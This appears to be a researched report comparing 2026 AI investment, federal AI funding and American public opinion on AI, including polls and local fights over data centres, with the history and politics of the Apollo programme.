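American government funding recovered within about ten years. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, which was to spend $1 billion over a decade on machines such as a driverless army vehicle. According to the National Research Council, total federal funding of AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Much of the increase paid for applied work, so researchers did not regain the freedom they had in the 1960s.

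### What companies and the government spend in 2026

The four largest spenders among American technology companies plan up to $740 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and their equipment. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The plans have grown since early 2026, when Amazon expected to spend $200 billion and Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, according to the economics newsletter Apricitas (2026).

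Not all of this $740 billion in capital expenditure is for AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and all four companies buy servers for ordinary business such as storing files, showing advertisements and running other firms' websites. They do not publish an exact split, partly because the same building, and sometimes the same chip, can serve both purposes. But the figure covers only four companies, and capital expenditure excludes most of what AI companies pay researchers.

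The buildings are a small part of the cost, and most of the money goes on the chips and other electronics inside. The US was spending a little over $2.4 billion a month on data-centre construction in January 2026, or about $29 billion a year, in 2021 dollars, according to Our World in Data's *How much is the US spending on building data centers?* (2026).

Government spending is tiny by comparison. The NSF, the main public funder of academic computer science in the United States, has said it spends more than $700 million a year on AI. The largest new effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade with AI. The Energy Department leads it. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion by July 2026, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Even if they spent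 it all in one year, it would be less than 1 per cent of what the four companies plan to spend.

The awards so far are fairly small. In October the Department of Energy announced $159 million for new projects and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year.

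Unlike the companies, the Genesis Mission depends on Congress for its funding. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers rejected the request. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that a Senate draft offers about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. The four companies plan to spend that much about every five and a half hours.

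Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding". Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, but partly as computing time and access to their models. Some scientists worry that the mission will take money from other research. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputes claims that his office is already doing so.

### How large is AI next to Apollo?

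In inflation-adjusted dollars, one year of these companies' spending would pay for the whole of Apollo at least twice. Apollo's total cost comes to about $309 billion in 2025 dollars using an index of aerospace prices, or $189 billion using consumer prices:

- $740 billion ÷ $309 billion = 2.4
- $740 billion ÷ $189 billion = 3.9

The second ratio is probably too high. The $189 billion figure multiplies Apollo's original cost by about 7.3, which is how much consumer prices have risen since 1973. NASA spent most of the money in the mid-1960s, and prices have risen roughly tenfold since then. Converting each year's spending separately would put Apollo's cost at about $250 billion and reduce the ratio to about three.

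A richer country can afford larger projects, so it also makes sense to compare each effort's spending with American GDP in the year that spending was highest. For Apollo that was 1966, when GDP was about $813 billion. For AI it is 2026 so far, with GDP at roughly $32 trillion. The AI companies also build abroad. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses 70 per cent as the American share when it estimates spending on network equipment, and the last row of the table applies that share to the companies' total spending.

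| | Spending | GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 1966 | $3 billion | $813 billion | 0.37% |
| All of NASA, 1966 | $5.9 billion | $813 billion | 0.73% |
| Four companies, 2026 | $740 billion | $32 trillion | 2.3% |
| Four companies, 2026, in the United States only | $518 billion | $32 trillion | 1.6% |

By this measure, the companies' American capital expenditure is more than four times as large as Apollo at its peak. AI spending would have to be about $118 billion a year, or 23 per cent of the $518 billion, to match Apollo's 0.37 per cent. AI's share is very likely higher than that, given how much of the recent growth comes from AI, so AI is very likely the bigger effort.

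National statistics allow a more cautious estimate. Epoch AI counts only the computer investment above the trend of 2015 to 2022, then adds data-centre construction and network equipment. A rough version of that sum for the end of 2025 starts with the increase in computer investment since late 2022, which was about $118 billion. Apricitas reports that this investment had risen by 77 per cent, to $270 billion a year. Construction adds $42 billion at current prices and network switches about $25 billion. The total of $185 billion was about 0.6 per cent of GDP, more than Apollo's share at its peak and slightly less than NASA's at its peak.

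That figure is probably too low, because official statistics miss many computer parts, and it predates the large increase in spending in 2026. Apricitas also gives a much higher figure, 3.5 per cent of GDP, but this includes more than $750 billion a year of investment in all kinds of software. Nobody knows AI's exact share of GDP, but on any reasonable count it is now larger than Apollo's was.

### What changes when investors pay

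Senator Fulbright proposed an amendment to cut Apollo's budget by 10 per cent, but no member of Congress can do the same to Amazon's. A company's managers decide what to build and must raise the money from profits, loans or the sale of shares. Customers, lenders and shareholders can refuse to provide it at any time.

Unlike Apollo, a private project also has to earn its money back. If a company buys $100 billion of chips that last five years, it needs to earn $20 billion a year from them to recover the price, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. Early in 2026, Apricitas noted that most technology companies' revenue had not sped up to match their spending, and that about 18 per cent of American firms were using AI directly in their business.

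The companies began the boom with large profits from other products, so they could wait for AI to become profitable. But The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital expenditure exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. A company that brings in $150 billion and spends $180 billion has to find the other $30 billion from savings, lenders or new shareholders, which makes it more vulnerable if lenders or investors change their minds.

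Share prices matter for the same reason. A company with a high share price can raise a given sum by selling fewer shares, and can pay staff in shares. If the price falls sharply, managers come under pressure to spend less, but they do not always have to give in. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can sell their shares but cannot overrule him.

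The $3 trillion in The Next Web's headline is what those four companies and Oracle have committed to spend in future, including some items unrelated to AI. Some of the commitments are leases of up to 30 years. These leases make it hard to cut spending quickly, because a company must keep paying for a leased data centre even if it has no customers. They would also make a collapse worse.

Private money for AI has disappeared suddenly before. In the 1980s the Strategic Computing Program attracted venture capital to companies that sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Then Sun Microsystems and others began to sell cheaper general-purpose machines that did the job well enough. Customers switched, and the Lisp machine industry collapsed without voters or Congress having to turn against AI.

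Having many funders also gives AI some protection. ALPAC and Lighthill could do so much damage because a few agencies paid for nearly everything in their fields. When DARPA ended its speech programme in the 1970s, IBM kept working on speech recognition with its own money. In 2026, if one company decides AI is a bad investment, its rivals can hire its researchers and buy its chips.

Public hostility could still reduce AI funding through these private decisions, but only if it made customers stop buying or led investors to expect that new laws would reduce profits. Telling a pollster that AI is dangerous has neither effect if the person still uses it at work every day.

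### Where government still matters

Companies need permission to build data centres. Local governments control land use, and state regulators and grid operators influence when a data centre gets electricity and what it pays. Demand for power is concentrated in a few places, above all Texas and the mid-Atlantic states, so a handful of authorities have a great deal of influence. Disputes over data centres have become a major outlet for public opposition. Apricitas reported that commercial electricity prices had risen by nearly 7 per cent over the previous year.

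Trade rules affect the cost of the AI boom more directly. The United States imports most of the computers in its data centres, largely from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia. In November 2025 nearly $42 billion of computers and parts entered the country tariff-free under an exemption from President Trump's trade restrictions. A 10 per cent tariff on the same goods would have cost importers about $4 billion that month, or $50 billion over a year. The government also decides which advanced chips American companies may sell to China, which limits how much they can earn there.

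Federal agencies buy from young companies, and their contracts can keep a company in business until it finds other customers. They also pay for university research that has no obvious product yet. The speech-recognition company Dragon Systems needed both kinds of help. Its founders, James and Janet Baker, developed their method at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1970s, as part of the speech programme that DARPA then ended. They started the company in 1982, and government research contracts helped to support it. In 1997 it released a program that let people dictate to a personal computer at normal speaking speed, more than twenty years after some DARPA managers had judged the original research a failure.

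## What does the public think of AI, and has it changed what gets built?

More Americans dislike AI than like it, and most want its development to slow down. Local campaigners have got some data centres cancelled, but the largest companies still raised their spending plans during 2026.

### How much the wording matters

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that chose people at random, because polls of volunteers who sign up online can be very inaccurate. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The table shows three of these surveys, along with Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* and an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). Gallup's figure for negative views comes from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

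| Date (2026) | Pollster | Sample | What people were judging | Negative | Positive | In between, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Pew | Adults | AI's impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| February–March | NBC News | 1,000 voters | Whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| March | Quinnipiac | 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do them more good or harm day to day | 55% | 34% | 11% |
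| May | Gallup | 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more good or harm | Nearly 40% | 9% | About half |
| June | Pew | 3,488 adults | The increased use of AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 39% |

The share with a positive view ranges from 9 to 34 per cent, mostly because Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, which many people chose. In every row, more people have a negative view of AI than a positive one. Questions about Apollo could produce a narrow majority for or against it, depending on whether they mentioned the price, but no wording in this table produces anything close to a majority in favour of AI.

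Americans are less hostile to AI than headlines saying they hate it suggest. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called its present effect on society mixed, while 35 per cent called it negative and 10 per cent positive. People are also less negative about AI's effect on themselves. In Pew's February survey, negative views led positive ones by 24 points on AI's effect on society, but by only eight points on its effect on respondents personally.

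However, people with strong views on AI's effect on society are mostly negative. Roser reports that in an October Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, 17 per cent thought AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent thought it was "extremely good".

### A jump in 2023

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, and reports the results in *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

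| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew described AI slightly differently in 2021, which may explain some of the difference between that year and later ones. The share who were more concerned has barely changed since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with claims of a sudden backlash in 2026.

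Other polls do show opinion worsening recently. The share of Americans telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to nearly 40 per cent in 2026, after two years of improving attitudes. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share angry about AI grew from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. These results can fit with Pew's, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could have become angry by 2026 and still given Pew the same answer.

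Gallup found that opinion of AI soured in 2026, especially among young adults. An earlier Gallup survey of Generation Z, cited in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*, found that the share who were excited about AI had fallen from 36 to 22 per cent. These findings suggest that hostility may not fade as older people die.

Liberals have also become more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will end humanity. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this. By 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. President Trump's support for the industry may have pushed liberals away from it, though the poll did not test this.

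### Speed and survival

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Sixty-four per cent said it was too fast, 8 per cent said it was too slow and about a quarter said it was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said it was too fast.

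Polls differ on how many people think AI is moving too fast. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that half of voters thought so, while an Economist/YouGov poll that spring found that over 70 per cent of Americans did, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*. YouGov polls volunteers, a kind of sample that Roser excluded.

Few people want AI development to speed up, even when pollsters mention competition with China. In a September poll for the Wall Street Journal, 28 per cent favoured going full speed ahead. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose careful development over rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China" (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found the same preference among 1,741 registered voters in February 2026. Competition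 with China does not seem to be a pressing reason for most people to support AI, just as competition with the Soviet Union never was for Apollo.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. They probably do, but a person can be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen while thinking it very unlikely. The share who were very concerned, 38 per cent, is a better estimate of how many people are seriously afraid.

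When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents harming humanity on their own. *Proceed with Caution*, Third Way's July survey of 1,000 voters, likewise found that people worried far more about immediate, practical harms than about abstract threats.

More of the public wants AI to slow down than to stop. In a Quinnipiac poll, 47 per cent said American AI companies should slow down, and 30 per cent said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not end it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent would make companies meet independent safety standards even if that delayed them. The question left out how long the delay would be and what people might lose by it, so some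 of that support would probably disappear in a real dispute.

### Disliking AI and using it anyway

More than a billion people use AI. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 53 per cent of voters in the United States use an AI tool at least once a week. Using AI does not seem to make people less worried about it. Rutgers found that 48 per cent of daily users were worried, compared with 50 per cent of all Americans.

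Gallup found that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern it called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). But in 34 of the 37 countries in Gallup's poll, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). A 32-country Ipsos survey in 2026 found people in Asia and Latin America more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

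Americans' hostility to AI shows little sign of driving customers away. Some use of AI is not really voluntary, since employers require it and search engines build it in, so the number of users is a poor measure of how many people are happy with it. This also lets companies keep users who resent their products.

### Whose fault is the hostility?

People in the industry often believe that Americans are hostile to AI because they have been misinformed, and that they would warm to it if they heard from more optimistic voices. Executives at several leading AI companies told Axios that the negative polls had surprised them.

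In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman replied that people fear AI because the companies selling it told them to. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to as much as 20 per cent within five years. Krugman thinks such warnings were meant to impress investors and scare businesses into adopting AI quickly.

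Amodei's forecast can't explain most of the hostility, because Pew recorded the big jump in concern two years before he made it. Krugman's argument is stronger when applied to older warnings, such as the public statement that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed in May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. His claim about motives is weaker, because an executive who sincerely expected mass unemployment would have said much the same as one trying to raise money.

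He also blames the industry for pushing AI on people who had not asked for it, and for losing the public's trust before ChatGPT existed. In 2015, 71 per cent of Americans told Pew that technology companies had a positive effect on the country, but by 2022 that goodwill had gone. This part of his case is convincing, because the distrust came before ChatGPT and has lasted. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so better advertising from those companies is unlikely to help.

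Krugman does not think suspicion of AI is just the usual suspicion of anything new, and he cites a 1999 survey that found very positive views of computers and the internet. But the most enthusiastic respondents were internet users, most of whom had chosen to go online. AI reached many people through their employer or search engine, so it is not surprising that people viewed the early internet more favourably.

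*Everyone agrees that you hate AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the argument of Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and fellow at MIT, who blames job insecurity for Americans' dislike of AI. He argues that Americans have more to fear from a technology that replaces workers. An American who loses a job can lose both income and health insurance, while an unemployed worker receives about 67 per cent of previous wages in Norway and 60 per cent in Germany. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next decade.

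The insecurity Kedrosky describes may help to explain why Americans are gloomier about AI than people in other rich countries, but not why people in rich countries are gloomier than those in poor ones. Many of the Asian and Latin American countries that are excited about AI offer the unemployed much less than Norway does, and Europeans are nervous despite their benefits. Kedrosky also says American pessimism cuts across political affiliation, which was truer in 2023 than it is now.

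### Would the public pay for AI research?

A person can distrust AI companies and still want the government to fund AI research, or like chatbots and not want to pay for them through taxes. Pollsters have asked much less about public funding than about whether people like AI. Harbath found voters deeply sceptical of multi-billion-dollar federal contracts for AI companies. But under a contract the government buys something from a company, and voters might answer quite differently if asked about funding a university laboratory looking for cures.

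AI safety research ought to win public support more easily, since about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But those adults may not be willing to pay for the research. Mentioning the cost reduced support for going to the Moon, and would probably do the same for safety research. Safety standards are popular partly because companies would bear the expense.

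### The fight over data centres

Some people oppose nearby data centres because they dislike AI, but neighbours also have practical complaints about noise, water, land and, above all, electricity bills. The New Republic cites a projection that residential electricity rates in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, will rise by up to 25 per cent by 2030. The investor Mark Cuban therefore went too far when he wrote in June 2026 that the fight "has nothing to do with data centers", which he said had become a proxy for hatred of AI and of the wealth it was creating.

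In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Krugman cites, 57 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre in their neighbourhood and 14 per cent said they would support one. Two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans were opposed. Most people would presumably also object to a large warehouse or a power station next door, so the poll does not show how much of the opposition is about AI.

A few opponents have turned to violence. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a proposed data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The same week a man attacked the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a petrol bomb. Such attacks are not evidence of what most people think, but they may make local politicians less willing to support a project.

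Peaceful opponents have been much more effective, because a data centre usually needs permission from a local board that a few hundred angry residents can influence. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months it counted $98 billion blocked or delayed, about three-quarters of it only delayed.

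Heatmap Pro, a research service that tracks energy and data-centre projects, counted at least 25 data-centre projects cancelled after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. Axios reports that the first quarter of 2026 then set a record. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley described public pushback as "emerging as a binding constraint", meaning that opposition, rather than money or demand, was starting to limit how much gets built.

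### What opponents stopped and what companies built

Opponents have blocked projects worth billions of dollars, but the industry's spending is also very large. If they blocked $25 billion of projects every quarter, about the rate Data Center Watch found in the spring of 2025, the total would be $100 billion a year, or 14 per cent of the $740 billion that the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. That percentage exaggerates the effect, because a project's announced value usually includes chips and covers several years, while the $740 billion is for a single year. However, cancellations have increased since spring 2025.

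A cancelled project does not always mean one fewer data centre. In October 2025 Microsoft abandoned a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, citing community feedback, and said it would look for another in the same part of the state. Two months earlier the city council in Tucson, Arizona, had unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a planned data centre that was to use city water. The developer carried on outside the city limits but switched to a cooling system that needed much less water, which was a real concession to opponents.

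Shortages would have slowed construction even without local opposition. Utilities can take years to connect a large new customer, and manufacturers of transformers and gas turbines have long waiting lists. Late in 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said the company's problem was no longer a shortage of chips but a lack of powered buildings to plug them into. Local opponents did not cause most of these shortages, but they can make them worse by fighting new power lines and power stations as well as data centres.

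These causes are hard to separate in any one case, because a developer may prefer to blame local opposition when it can't get enough electricity, or to tell investors that electricity was the problem when it has lost a planning fight. Lists of projects cancelled "amid" opposition, such as Heatmap Pro's, therefore probably include some that would have failed anyway. They also leave out sites that developers never proposed.

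The companies' total spending is a better guide to whether opposition has held back the industry as a whole. The boom did not shrink at the national level. Amazon and Alphabet each raised their spending plans for 2026 by roughly $20 billion between early in the year and October, despite the record quarter for cancellations. Without the opposition, they might have planned to spend more or built faster for the same money.

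Investors behaved similarly. Axios found them still "raining money" on the industry, even though the investment bank Jefferies told clients that the setbacks were "sapping confidence" and SpaceX warned in its prospectus that society's reaction to AI could lead to restrictions or prohibitions. The SpaceX warning is weaker evidence of concern than it seems, because companies selling shares list almost every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

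### Local pauses and a national moratorium

Some local governments have temporarily stopped considering proposals for new data centres. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, banned new applications for a year after residents fought a secretive proposal, and many other towns and counties have since adopted pauses. A pause gives officials time to write rules on noise, water and distance from houses, but it also sends developers to places without one.

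State governments have been more reluctant. In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first state legislature to pass a temporary ban on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She said a moratorium was appropriate in principle but objected that the bill made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in Jay. She put jobs in one town ahead of a policy she otherwise supported, much as senators who agreed with Apollo's critics had held back from acting against the programme because of the jobs it provided.

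In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres, to last until Congress passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment. A national ban would remove the main weakness of local ones, which is that developers can move to the next county, though they could still move abroad. But the proposal had almost no chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, under a president who opposed slowing down. The polls don't clearly support it either. Most people want AI to slow down, but only 30 per cent told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

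### Have politicians responded?

In May 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* predicted that public alarm would reverse the industry's political gains. Five weeks later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. The forecast was right about that vote, but in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

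Officials have responded to public opinion most clearly on electricity bills. In his State of the Union address in February 2026, Trump acknowledged that many Americans were worried about data centres raising their bills, and announced a pledge by technology companies to pay for the power they needed. Microsoft had made a similar promise in January, though The New Republic points out that nobody independent would check whether it was kept. These promises address the cost of building data centres and who pays it, but they do not limit the number of data centres that companies can build.

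Most of the public wants AI to be regulated, not just covered by pledges. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Rutgers found that 59 per cent favoured strict regulation and 25 per cent favoured minimal rules. Some Democrats have taken up the demand for regulation. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen called for the country to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and testing.

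It is less clear whether voters care enough about AI to make politicians act. Harbath found that 81 per cent thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But almost any serious subject seems important when a poll asks about it alone, and this question also mentioned jobs, which voters always care about. A better poll would ask people to rank AI against prices, health care and immigration. Space policy ranked low in such polls even when NASA was popular.

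### Money and votes in 2026

The AI industry funded both sides of the debate over regulation ahead of the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports regulation.

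Krugman wrote in June that most of the AI industry's efforts to elect its allies and defeat its critics had failed, and that taking AI money was starting to look "politically toxic". He did not list the races, and he wrote more than four months before the general election. Many of Leading the Future's early advertisements did not mention AI, which suggests that its strategists doubted the subject would win votes.

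By the autumn, data centres had become a prominent issue in several major contests, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But the congressional elections of 3 November gave voters no simple way to vote for or against AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet only 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on the issue, while 21 per cent trusted Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

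Voters have more influence when they elect the officials who make decisions about electricity. In November 2025, after a series of increases in power bills, two Democrats each won about 60 per cent of the vote and unseated Republicans on the five-member commission that regulates Georgia's largest utility. The following month, before the winners took office, the commission approved roughly 10 gigawatts of new generating capacity, most of it for data centres.

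## Does the comparison with Apollo hold for AI?

Apollo is a fair guide to what could happen to the American government's AI research programme, but a poor one for the companies' data centres, which have more in common with nuclear power stations.

### Who compares AI with what

The American government compares its AI programme, the Genesis Mission, with Apollo. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) calls the mission "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the government had not mobilised its scientists and laboratories on this scale since Apollo, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). But the order that created the mission committed no money to it. By contrast, less than two months after Kennedy's 1961 speech, Congress authorised a space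 budget 60 per cent above Eisenhower's January request, as Gisler and Sornette recount. In 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission, roughly 2 per cent of Apollo's cost after inflation (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*).

Apollo can also reassure an unpopular AI industry. The Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, recounts how Americans opposed the Moon landing and later came to revere it. Its article doesn't mention AI, but readers can easily infer that AI may come to be admired too. That inference holds only if the technology turns out well. The American supersonic airliner was also unpopular, and few people look back on it with pride.

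In *Lessons from history*, Verity Harding (2020), a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, draws a lesson about rules rather than funding. She praises the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which governments on both sides of the Cold War declared space exploration "the province of all mankind" before anyone had walked on the Moon. She thinks the treaty succeeded partly because its aims were so modest, and that governments could reach a similar agreement on AI. She admits that the treaty's drafters did not foresee private companies in space.

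That gap matters more for AI, because companies already dominate it. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, points out that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. In a review of Harding's later book, *AI Needs You*, he calls the space race a curious example for an argument about public participation, since one man, Elon Musk, now dominates American spaceflight. This is a fair complaint about space today, but it doesn't show that the treaty was a mistake. *AI Needs You* also uses the early internet and in vitro fertilisation as examples, and according to Chesterman, Harding finds the debates over biotechnology in the 1970s and 1980s closest to those over AI.

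Marcus compares AI with the Vietnam War because the United States kept fighting for years despite evidence that it was not working, at a cost of about a trillion dollars in today's money. He asks whether investment in AI could be a similar mistake. The comparison is weak on results, since he says the war achieved nothing, whereas more than a billion people use AI. The war also casts doubt on his hope that a public backlash will lead AI to a better place. By late 1968 Gallup found that most Americans thought sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake, but the last combat troops did not leave until 1973.

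People on opposite sides of the debate over restricting AI cite nuclear power as a precedent. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the antinuclear movement "effectively destroyed" the American industry and fears the same for AI. Just Security (2025) warns that one disaster could lead to rules that stifle AI. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* presents the history as encouraging, because regulators made new reactors uneconomic while the rest of society carried on as before. It argues that a country could therefore stop AI without becoming a police state. All three overstate the influence of protesters and regulators, since slowing demand for electricity had already led American utilities to cancel dozens of reactors.

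### Was Apollo a bubble?

Apollo and AI could both be examples of what Gisler and Sornette call a "societal bubble", in which over-enthusiastic people invest more than a sober calculation would justify. A small group starts the bubble, and each new supporter makes it easier for the next one to join. For Apollo, the group included the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and, later, Vice President Johnson, who lobbied politicians and business leaders. Gisler and Sornette think bubbles are useful on the whole, because they lead people to fund discoveries that a cautious society never would. Their other examples include the British railway boom of the 1840s and the Human Genome Project.

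The theory fits the people who worked on Apollo better than it fits the public. Gus Grissom, who later died in the Apollo 1 fire, told Webb before a flight in 1965 that "The conquest of space is worth the risk of life." But some of the risk-taking that Gisler and Sornette describe happened before Apollo, so Apollo's bubble can't have caused it. John Stapp, for example, rode a rocket sled in 1953 to find out how much deceleration a body could stand. Gisler and Sornette also concede that the public's commitment was "swaying", but even that overstates it, since most people told Gallup in 1961 that they did not want to pay.

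Part of Gisler and Sornette's argument is circular. They call the enthusiasm excessive because it faded soon after the first landing, but people lose interest in most projects once they are finished, including projects that were worth the money.

If Apollo was a bubble, the enthusiasm came from politicians, engineers and contractors, while much of the public had doubts. AI in 2026 has a similar split between keen investors and a wary public. Unfavourable polls are therefore not evidence that an AI bubble is about to burst, or that no bubble exists. If one did burst, it would probably leave less behind than the railway boom did, because railway track lasts for decades, while companies may replace a data centre's chips after about five years.

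### Money and the finish line

The largest difference between Apollo and AI is that Apollo was publicly funded, while most AI spending is private. Private funding protects that spending from public opinion as long as investors expect a profit.

It does not protect the Genesis Mission, or university research that depends on federal grants. Chesterman notes that in 2021 the government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. If an angry public persuaded Congress to cut AI funding, universities and national laboratories would bear the cuts, and the companies that people distrust would lose very little.

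Apollo also had a clear end point. Max Scott writes in *Beyond the Space Race* that moments such as the landing "provided closure and public validation". Many people describe the goal of AI as artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and perform about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, but they don't agree on a definition. The Department of Energy wants the Genesis Mission to double the productivity and impact of American research, but officials could argue for years about whether it had succeeded.

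The lack of a clear end point helps AI funding in one way, because Congress will have no obvious moment to declare the job done and stop paying. But officials may never have a success as clear as the Moon landing to show for the money. Governments have cut funding for AI research before because expert reviewers thought it had not delivered what researchers had promised.

### Power bills, customers and local votes

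Taxpayers paid for Apollo, but it otherwise hardly affected their daily lives. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and many people expect to pay for it. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *The Cloud Has to Be Built Somewhere* cites an estimate that data centres could use 9 to 17 per cent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 or 5 per cent in 2024.

AI faces local opposition that Apollo never faced. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71 per cent of adults opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53 per cent opposed a nuclear plant (Fortune (2026)). Reuters and Ipsos found lower opposition to data centres, at 57 per cent, probably because the two polls offered different answers. Only 2 per cent of Gallup's respondents were neither for nor against, compared with 29 per cent in the other poll.

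AI has a great advantage over Apollo because people use it. Customers bring in money, and a politician who restricted AI nationally would take away something many voters rely on. Nuclear power was less secure, because its customers could get identical electricity from coal. Governments also find it easier to block a new product than to remove an established one, which may be why many European countries restricted genetically modified crops but still burn oil. The longer people use AI at work, the harder it will be to restrict. But using AI gives people no reason to accept a data centre next door, since a chatbot works just as well from one in another state.

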